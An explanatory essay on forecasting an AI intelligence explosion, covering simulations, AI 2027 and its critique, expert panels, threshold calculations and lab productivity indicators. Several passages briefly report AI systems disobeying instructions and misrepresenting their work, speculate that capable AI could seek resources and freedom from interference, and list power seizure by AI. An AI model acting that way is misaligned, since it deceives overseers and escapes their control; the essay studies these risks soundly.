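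The same inventions can have very different effects depending on their order. AI that helps people to make pathogens might arrive before or after companies know how to prevent its misuse. Suppose a forecaster expects the safeguard six months before the threat, and each date has a standard error of a year. If the two errors are independent, there is still a 36 per cent chance that the threat comes first. The order is easier to predict if both dates depend mainly on the general pace of AI, because a surprise then moves them together, and a forecaster could be years out on both and still get the order right.

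Jones adds a reason to expect harm before benefits. In an economy with weak links, almost every link has to improve before output rises much, but damage to just one can do great harm. AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to GDP, yet it could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

This imbalance isn't universal. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, and Chan and colleagues think they could keep pace with each other. They also note that AI may speed up safety research, and that advances in areas that favour defenders could make the world more stable.

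### People who act on the forecast

Forecasts about AI can change what they predict, because governments, companies and the public read them and respond. Chan and colleagues give the example of a state that might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this could threaten or attack the state beforehand, so the forecast might cause a war and prevent the explosion it described. Investors who believed the same forecast could instead make the explosion happen sooner by paying for more chips.

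A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will respond to the forecast. Suppose the risk of a serious accident is 30 per cent if nobody acts, and the government takes precautions in proportion to the published forecast p, reducing the risk to 0.30 − 0.5p. If the forecaster publishes 30 per cent, the risk falls to 15 per cent, so the forecast is too high. The only forecast that matches the risk after the government responds is 20 per cent, because publishing it reduces the risk to 20 per cent.

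In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast of this kind generally exists if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. But political responses are often abrupt. If a risk is 30 per cent without government action, and the government will pass a law cutting it to 5 per cent only when the forecast is 10 per cent or more, no published forecast can be correct. Any forecast of 10 per cent or more lowers the risk to 5 per cent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30.

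Forecasters usually deal with this by making a separate forecast for each possible response. Karger and colleagues did so for six policies. Economists expected a retraining programme to raise the share of adults in the labour force by 1 percentage point in the rapid scenario, and a universal basic income to lower it by 2 points. These effects are small compared with the 80 per cent interval for that share in 2050 in the same scenario, which runs from 45.5 to 61 per cent. On this evidence, the response to forecasts is a minor source of uncertainty about employment. But the six policies didn't include a halt to AI development or a war. A forecaster would also need to know how likely each response was.

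### Whether the effects are unknowable in principle

The sources of uncertainty discussed so far could all be studied, but in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that once people create an intelligence greater than their own, the models they use to understand the world will stop working. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they could no longer realistically imagine the future past that point. The reasoning is that later events would depend on the ideas of minds cleverer than ours, and anyone who could work out those ideas in advance would already be as clever.

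Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) uses a chess example to show that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A spectator can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, without being able to play as well as he does. But the same spectator can confidently predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary opponent, because Kasparov is much more skilled.

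A spectator who predicts that Kasparov will win a chess game assumes that he is trying to win. If he secretly wanted to lose, the prediction would be wrong even though he was just as skilful. This is a serious problem when forecasting what AI will do, because developers may not know what goals their systems have. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their work. A forecaster who doesn't know an AI's goals might still expect it to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference if it is capable, because these are useful for almost any goal. Predictions are also harder when competitors are equally strong. The spectator can't say which of two equal players will win, and several companies or states might have comparable AI.

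We can predict that White will win a chess game without knowing whether a particular pawn will survive. For most people, the second kind of question is more important when it comes to an intelligence explosion.

Physical limits let forecasters make some predictions without knowing what an AI wants. Just as Kasparov can't give checkmate with only a king, a data centre with a one-gigawatt power supply can't use more than about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, however clever the AI inside it. But forecasters can easily mistake the limits of present methods for the limits of physics. No law of physics requires a factory to take two years to build, and a much cleverer engineer might find a faster method or a way to manage without the factory.

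Vinge's argument is therefore strongest for the detailed plans of systems that are far beyond human ability and whose goals nobody knows. It is much weaker for the first months of an explosion, when AI might be only slightly better than the best researchers and still depend on known chips, power stations and companies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't certain when AI will match human researchers, though they think it fairly likely within two decades. They still list the challenges they expect to follow, including seizures of power by AI or by the people who control it, new weapons of mass destruction, disputes over the rights of digital beings, and a scramble for resources in space. Such a list can be useful long before anyone knows the timing. H. G. Wells, for example, wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before Hiroshima.

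The list of challenges can't be complete, and it allows for destructive technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Readers also can't tell from it which challenge will come first, so a government with the time and money to prepare for only two would still have to guess which two to choose.

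## How forecasters produce numbers and scenarios without the missing values

Nobody has measured r, λ or σ well, yet forecasters publish probabilities for an intelligence explosion, and some publish dates. They produce these forecasts by simulating thousands of explosions, asking panels of people, or writing one detailed scenario. A simulation uses a range of values for each unknown, while a scenario assumes a single value. Panel members each make their own judgments about the unknowns, and nobody else can check their reasoning.

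### Simulating thousands of explosions

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller gives each unknown a probability distribution. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the equations, records the outcome and starts again with new values. If 570 runs out of 1,000 end in an explosion, the model's probability of an explosion is 57 per cent.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used this method in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed, and software progress follows the standard model with two additions. Labour and compute combine with a σ of exactly 1, and r falls as software improves, reaching zero when software hits its ceiling.

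Each run draws four inputs.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Interviews with researchers and a simple economic model |
| r at the start, allowing for fixed compute | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | One measured value, adjusted five times |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses about what lies beyond it |
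| Returns to extra labour (λ times labour's weight in research) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Judgement |

In 57 per cent of the runs, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18 per cent it makes at least ten. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60 and 20 per cent and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. "Years of progress" includes AI's recent gains from growing compute, which they take to be half the total. Software therefore has to make six years of its own progress to produce three years of overall progress.

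The initial speed-up alone gives almost the same results as the full simulation. Suppose progress jumped at the start and then ran at a constant speed, with no ceiling. A sixfold jump would be enough for three years of progress in one, and a twentyfold jump for ten. The assumed distribution makes each doubling between 2 and 32 equally likely, so it gives a 60 per cent chance of at least a sixfold jump and a 17 per cent chance of at least a twentyfold one. The match with the full simulation is partly luck, because r and the ceiling make some runs faster and others slower, but the initial speed-up is probably the best place to start for a reader who disputes the headline figures.

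The evidence for that input is thin. Five AI researchers estimated that such AI would speed up overall progress by 2 to 20 times. Their average was about 5, which implies 10 for software. Their separate estimates for each source of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28. Interviews about how much work researchers could do with a tenth of their compute led to an estimate of 21, and the economic model gives 15. The lowest estimate, 5, was for a somewhat less capable AI. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

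They reached the middle value for r in a similar way. They started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because more efficient training also yields more capable researchers. They then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training. Next they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines to design algorithms for, and to 1.2 because good ideas would become scarcer before full automation.

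The doubling is a compromise between an estimate of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without it, the other adjustments would give r a middle value of about 0.6. If the range still ran from a third of that value to three times it, the chance that r starts above 1 would drop from 58 to 27 per cent.

### How a guess becomes a probability

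When data can't identify a parameter, the modeller's choice of range directly affects the forecast, so even a wide range isn't a neutral way to admit ignorance.

The forecaster who knows that r is exactly 1.4 but has only a history of steady growth cannot determine λ. If software's first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within three years whenever λ is at least 0.60. Four modellers could use the same equation and data and report the following probabilities.

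| Assumption about λ | Probability of tenfold speed within three years |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, all values equally likely | 24% |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 1, each doubling equally likely | 42% |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 1, all values equally likely | 57% |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 1, all values equally likely | 79% |

These figures are calculated from the modellers' assumptions. Two of the modellers use the same range but differ by 15 percentage points because they spread the probability differently within it. Running the simulation a million times would only make each modeller's own estimate more precise, and more years of steady growth would not bring the four estimates closer together.

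A simulation also can't show uncertainty about anything it holds fixed. All of Davidson and Houlden's runs use a σ of 1, although Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were about 2.6 and about zero. Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling has a similar problem at its upper end. The possible gains they listed beyond the efficiency of human learning came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. That may well be sensible, but it excludes the largest explosions from the simulation.

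They also tested a version in which each new model takes time to train, and the headline probabilities changed by at most two percentage points. This is evidence that retraining matters little in their model. But both versions draw r and the initial speed-up from the same distributions, so the comparison can't be used to check whether the probabilities are right.

### AI 2027 and the curve behind it

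Earlier simulations estimated when AI would be able to take over research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of them, Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE. Both used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. They divided AI research into tasks and automated more of them as training runs grew. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with the newer data his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's middle settings give 2034.

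The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its technical supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), simulates the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of 30 times as many programmers as a company employs, each as good as the company's best and 30 times as fast. In one version of the model, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a median arrival date of 2027 and an 80 per cent interval from 2025 to 2039.

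The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. It starts with tasks of 15 minutes, at an 80 per cent success rate, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. In about 40 per cent of the simulations, each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

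so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, made this the centre of a long review. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, pointed out that even an AI with a horizon of a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

The curve's equation gives nearly the same date for a superhuman coder from almost any starting level of AI, so it makes very little use of the evidence about how good AI is now. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years, with 2,000 working hours in a year. The curve reaches that threshold in about 37 months from a horizon of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. These figures leave out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

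titotal also found that the 10 per cent figure had no uncertainty attached in the original simulations, although it strongly affected the result. METR's record had only 11 data points, and two curves with three parameters each fitted it almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. In all, titotal drew six curves that could arguably fit the record if one accepted plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

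Some of the problems were mistakes rather than matters of judgement. The team had publicised a graph that did not come from the model. The supplement described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen. Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had informed those dates.

In a reply under the review, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500 for them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, called their forecast "(unfortunately)" the best in the world, and challenged critics to produce a better one. They first wrote that the criticism would not change their median much, and later added that it might.

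Their strongest point is that leaving out a factor is also a guess. A model with no feedback from AI to AI research assumes that the feedback is zero, and nobody has measured that either. But the best available model may still be too inaccurate to rely on, and titotal's curves are a good reason to doubt any exact date. Publishing the code lets readers replace the assumptions they reject. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal's review, reports that its writer had set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the simulation.

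### What changed when the modellers tried again

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. It covers the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and then an intelligence explosion. With Lifland's middle settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, almost five years later than in the accelerating version of the old model.

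*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of the delay to new parameter estimates, another to slower expected growth in compute and staff, and about one more to the addition of compute for experiments, which the old model left out. The remaining two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model was accidentally built on the assumption that software improvements never get harder to find, and it had a bug in its estimate of AI's help with research.

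Most of the revision came from changes to the model rather than from news about AI. December 2031 is still well inside Lifland's original interval of 2025 to 2039, so someone who had used the interval would have been far less surprised than someone who remembered only "2027".

The new model also tends to produce slower progress after full automation. With middle settings, improvements in research taste alone can't keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. AI can still become superintelligent quickly in some of the other runs because the model also allows compute to grow.

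Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjust the model's output by hand. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43 per cent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60 per cent, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. He also moved his median date for automated coding later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. According to the model's documentation, only some of its parameters have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses, so a 17-point adjustment is in keeping with the way its inputs were chosen.

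In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again and reported somewhat more confidence because the model and its evidence had improved. These revisions concern when an explosion starts more than how fast it proceeds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected little new evidence about the speed within a year, and that disputes about how to model it mattered more than better parameter values.

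### Asking experts and superforecasters

A panel of forecasters can weigh considerations that nobody knows how to put into an equation, but its answers depend on who takes part and how they interpret the question.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts and ten superforecasters. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, and about half had done machine learning research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site.

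The main question was whether "effective compute" would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. Effective compute accounts for both larger training runs and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

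The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. METR then asked both groups what their probabilities would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Success at RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed the forecasts little, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

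The two groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

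With eight people, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their answer can move it noticeably. Answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. Judging by their written explanations, participants also interpreted some of the definitions differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel is far larger. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute questioned experts, superforecasters and members of the public in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

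Forecasters estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 per cent and, assuming the panel did agree, gave 2050 as the middle year, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with 2047 as their middle year. Quoting 2050 alone overstates the experts' confidence, because combining their two medians gives only about a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050.

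These answers are also of little use for forecasting an explosion, which requires only the narrow skills of AI research and could begin well before AGI under this definition. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 but think progress would then slow down.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasting panels have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute also found that both groups had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

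More recent forecasts have quickly become outdated. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader cautioned in a comment under the post that the set had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

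In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey finished, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by a METR researcher, published forecasts of AI's programming ability in January and a month later described them as much too conservative.

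It would be reasonable to raise a panel's forecasts of next year's test scores on this evidence, but not to raise its probability of an intelligence explosion by the same proportion. All these scores come from a period when people did most of the research and companies kept buying more chips. A forecaster who was wrong about every benchmark could still be right that r is below 1. Extending a straight line could have predicted every benchmark correctly, but the line contains no information about whether progress speeds up after full automation.

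The explosion question won't produce much of a record of its own either. Suppose we trust METR's two groups equally, and no threefold acceleration happens before 2029. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 92 per cent chance and the experts 80, so our trust in the superforecasters should rise only from 50 per cent to about 53. If the acceleration does happen, our trust in the experts should rise to about 71 per cent, but by then the forecast will be of little use. Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they get hundreds of answers a year, whereas people forecasting an intelligence explosion might get one in a lifetime.

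80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast. It finds that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction probably revised too little at first. But dates can move both earlier and later, as the AI Futures Project's did within a single year.

### Stories and war games

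AI 2027 became famous for its story rather than its simulations. Unlike someone giving a probability, the writer of a story has to say what happens each month, who makes each decision and what that person knows at the time.

Writing out a scenario in detail can reveal steps that don't fit together. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, software eventually doubles about every two weeks. If a writer also has a government committee meet once a month to review the latest model, the writer will notice that the model under review is always about two doublings out of date, and will have to change either the committee or the plot. Someone who had written only "r = 1.39" and "the government supervises development" might never have seen the conflict.

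Detail makes a story less likely to come true, however. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. With 20 such steps, the probability is about 1 per cent. Yet each added step can make the story easier to imagine, so readers may become more convinced as the probability falls.

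In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says specific ones are worth working through even if each is unlikely. When the writing began, Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027. By publication it had moved later, though most of the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years.

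The most likely year for an event and the median year can be quite different. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 15 per cent in 2027, 13 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in each of 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 75 per cent chance that the event won't happen by the end of 2027. Anyone writing a scenario has to choose one year, and readers can easily mistake that year for the forecast.

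The low probability of one exact scenario is not evidence against the general kind of event it describes. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but some order always comes up. To argue against a rapid intelligence explosion, a critic has to show that many different routes to it are unlikely, not just that one month in AI 2027 is implausible.

War games test the decisions that people make in a scenario. Players take the roles of company heads, governments and sometimes the AI systems themselves, and a referee decides what follows from their moves. Players may make moves that a lone writer would not have thought of. If three people playing the American president in separate games all seize control of the leading laboratory, forecasters have good reason to take nationalisation seriously.

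It is still weak evidence about how likely nationalisation is, because players risk nothing and know that something dramatic is supposed to happen. War games also provide no evidence about r, because the referee chooses the speed of the explosion, for example by announcing that automated researchers have doubled the company's progress since the last round.

### What agreement between forecasts is worth

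If a simulation, a panel and a scenario all pointed to rapid progress, they would be only partly independent evidence for it, because they share many of their inputs. Davidson and Houlden took some of their estimates of the initial speed-up from the research for AI 2027, and they cite the thought experiment about slow corporations that Lifland wrote with Greenblatt. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's time horizon, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does too. METR's experts all had experience forecasting AI and had probably read some of this work.

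Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that they share. Suppose each forecast of a date has two errors, one shared by all the forecasts and one unique to it, each typically five years. A single forecast will typically be out by about seven years. If both errors were independent across forecasts, the average of 100 forecasts would be out by about eight months. But when one error is shared, the average is still out by about five years, because only the unique errors cancel.

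Disagreement between forecasts can be more apparent than real. Davidson and Houlden's 57 per cent and the METR experts' 20 per cent look incompatible, but the simulation assumes that AI has already taken over all the research, whereas METR's question also required the acceleration to happen before 2029. Someone who thought there was a 35 per cent chance of full automation early enough could accept the 57 per cent and still answer 20, since 0.35 × 0.57 is 0.20. (The two definitions of a threefold acceleration also differ slightly.)

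Other disagreements are real and more useful. Davidson and Houlden's inputs give a 58 per cent chance that progress initially accelerates on fixed compute. The AI Futures Project's equivalent, which counts only improvements in research taste, is 38 per cent. Davidson and Houlden start from the efficiency of algorithms and convert everything into a number of parallel researchers, while the AI Futures Project asks how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. A direct measurement of how AI's research taste improves with training would therefore help decide between the two estimates, unlike another survey about the date of AGI.

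A perfect measurement of r would barely affect the dispute between METR's two groups about extreme events, because the dispute depends on how long power stations take to build and whether governments would intervene.

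## Thresholds, indicators and experiments that could reduce the uncertainty

Simulations, panels and scenarios all require someone to guess values that nobody has measured. Another method is to leave the most uncertain quantity unspecified, calculate how large it would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself, and compare that threshold with observations. Similarly, someone opening a café can calculate how many customers a day would cover the rent, then count the people who walk past, without predicting sales.

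### The gain in research effort that would be enough

Cunningham and colleagues applied this method in 2026 to a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and progress keeps accelerating by itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Across past models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount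 as doubling compute.

They had almost no evidence about the remaining step, from capability to research effort. Calling its elasticity ε, they solved for it:

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.15

For each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to lead to another, each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which would then double research effort, and the extra effort would double efficiency again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive to meet this threshold.

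Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In a more recent Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that averages ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent a point. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise productivity by only a further 48 per cent, and the gains would shrink with each cycle of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but they think the gain per point is rising.

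### How easily the answer changes

The product of the three elasticities is 0.56 on these figures. The other rows below change one assumption at a time, and most were calculated with the same formula rather than taken from published results.

| Assumption | Product of the three elasticities |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 |
| Staff are 2 times as productive, not 4 | 0.28 |
| Staff are 11.7 times as productive | 1.00 |
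| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| The return to research is 1.9 | 1.07 |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, not 3 | 1.18 |

Three of these changes push the product above 1, and none of them is absurd. Much of the gain probably came late, because AI was of little use to researchers in early 2025. The tenfold figure is in Cunningham and colleagues' own list of estimates and covers every stage of a model's development, whereas the threefold figure they used covers only its main training.

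The row with a return of 1.9 is misleading, though. That estimate for language models comes from publication counts, which measure only labour, whereas the calibration divides by the growth of all inputs, including compute. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute together is 0.96, which gives a product of 0.54.

Other corrections make the product smaller. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort may also have started growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such agents made up 5 per cent of research spending, growth at that rate would reduce the return to research to about 0.7, unless algorithms had also started improving faster.

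The staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Even if the models matched, a fourfold gain would reach the threshold only if the gap were 9 points or less.

Spending data could provide a separate check. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the missing elasticity equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, and γ compares the value of a more capable model with the value of more copies. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from older estimates, which makes one ECI point as valuable as 16 to 35 per cent more copies. To reach the threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and slightly more than all of it if γ is 0.15. The range for γ is unreliable because it combines two studies with different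 tasks and models. S is an ordinary accounting figure, but no company publishes it.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories do publish other figures, the best known of which comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues describe this figure as the share of research and development work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision, and report that it rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

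The index measures a share of work, and that share can rise without AI replacing anybody. Suppose a laboratory's staff lead 100 projects, and Claude then takes on 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude now leads 26 per cent of the projects, while people lead as many as before. The figures are also hard to extrapolate. A straight line through the March and August values reaches 90 per cent in September 2027, and an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in January. Neither projection allows for the last tasks being the hardest.

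OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than 1 before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025.

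However, the ratio measures the agents' running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug. OpenAI says that its available compute also grew, which could explain some of the extra experiments. It used another AI system to measure how often agents succeed and left out cases whose outcome was unclear. Even among the successes, more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work.

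OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition even if people chose every research question.

Self-reported productivity is even harder to interpret. If coding takes up 60 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher may honestly report a tenfold gain, but the whole job is only 2.2 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing more code. People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A chart that would have taken a day to make by hand looks like a day saved, even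 if it was worth only five minutes of work.

Estimates also differ on how much AI progress as a whole speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and offers a guess that progress would double if researchers did everything about five times as fast. Even a true fourfold gain could therefore be nearly enough to double the pace or far too little, depending on which estimate is right.

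### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much Anthropic's AI progress had sped up. From August to October, its researchers had worked with Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was achieving in one year what had previously taken about two. On the company's own index of benchmarks, progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to account for other uncertainties.

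METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and found that growth in compute didn't explain it. It also found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls that autumn, some staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, so personal impressions differed greatly from measured progress.

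A twelvefold gain would pass the 11.7-fold threshold for a model 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the threshold rises with every further point. For a model 20 points above, it would be nearly 22-fold.

METR's result is better evidence of acceleration than any survey, because it measures what Anthropic produced. It does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because the company was still adding compute, and a good AI assistant can double the pace of research once without the next model doubling it again. METR also warned that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup.

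Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

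### What companies could publish

McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but it applies much less to aggregate figures. For example, a company can say that it spends 20 per cent of its research budget on running AI agents without revealing what the agents discovered.

Much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to release consists of aggregate figures. The most important are the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The division of spending is useful because a company that spends well will put more money into inputs that add more to research. If it spends a third of its budget on staff, that is evidence that 1 per cent more staff would add about a third of a per cent to research effort. Even if the company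 is wrong about what works, the figures show what it believes.

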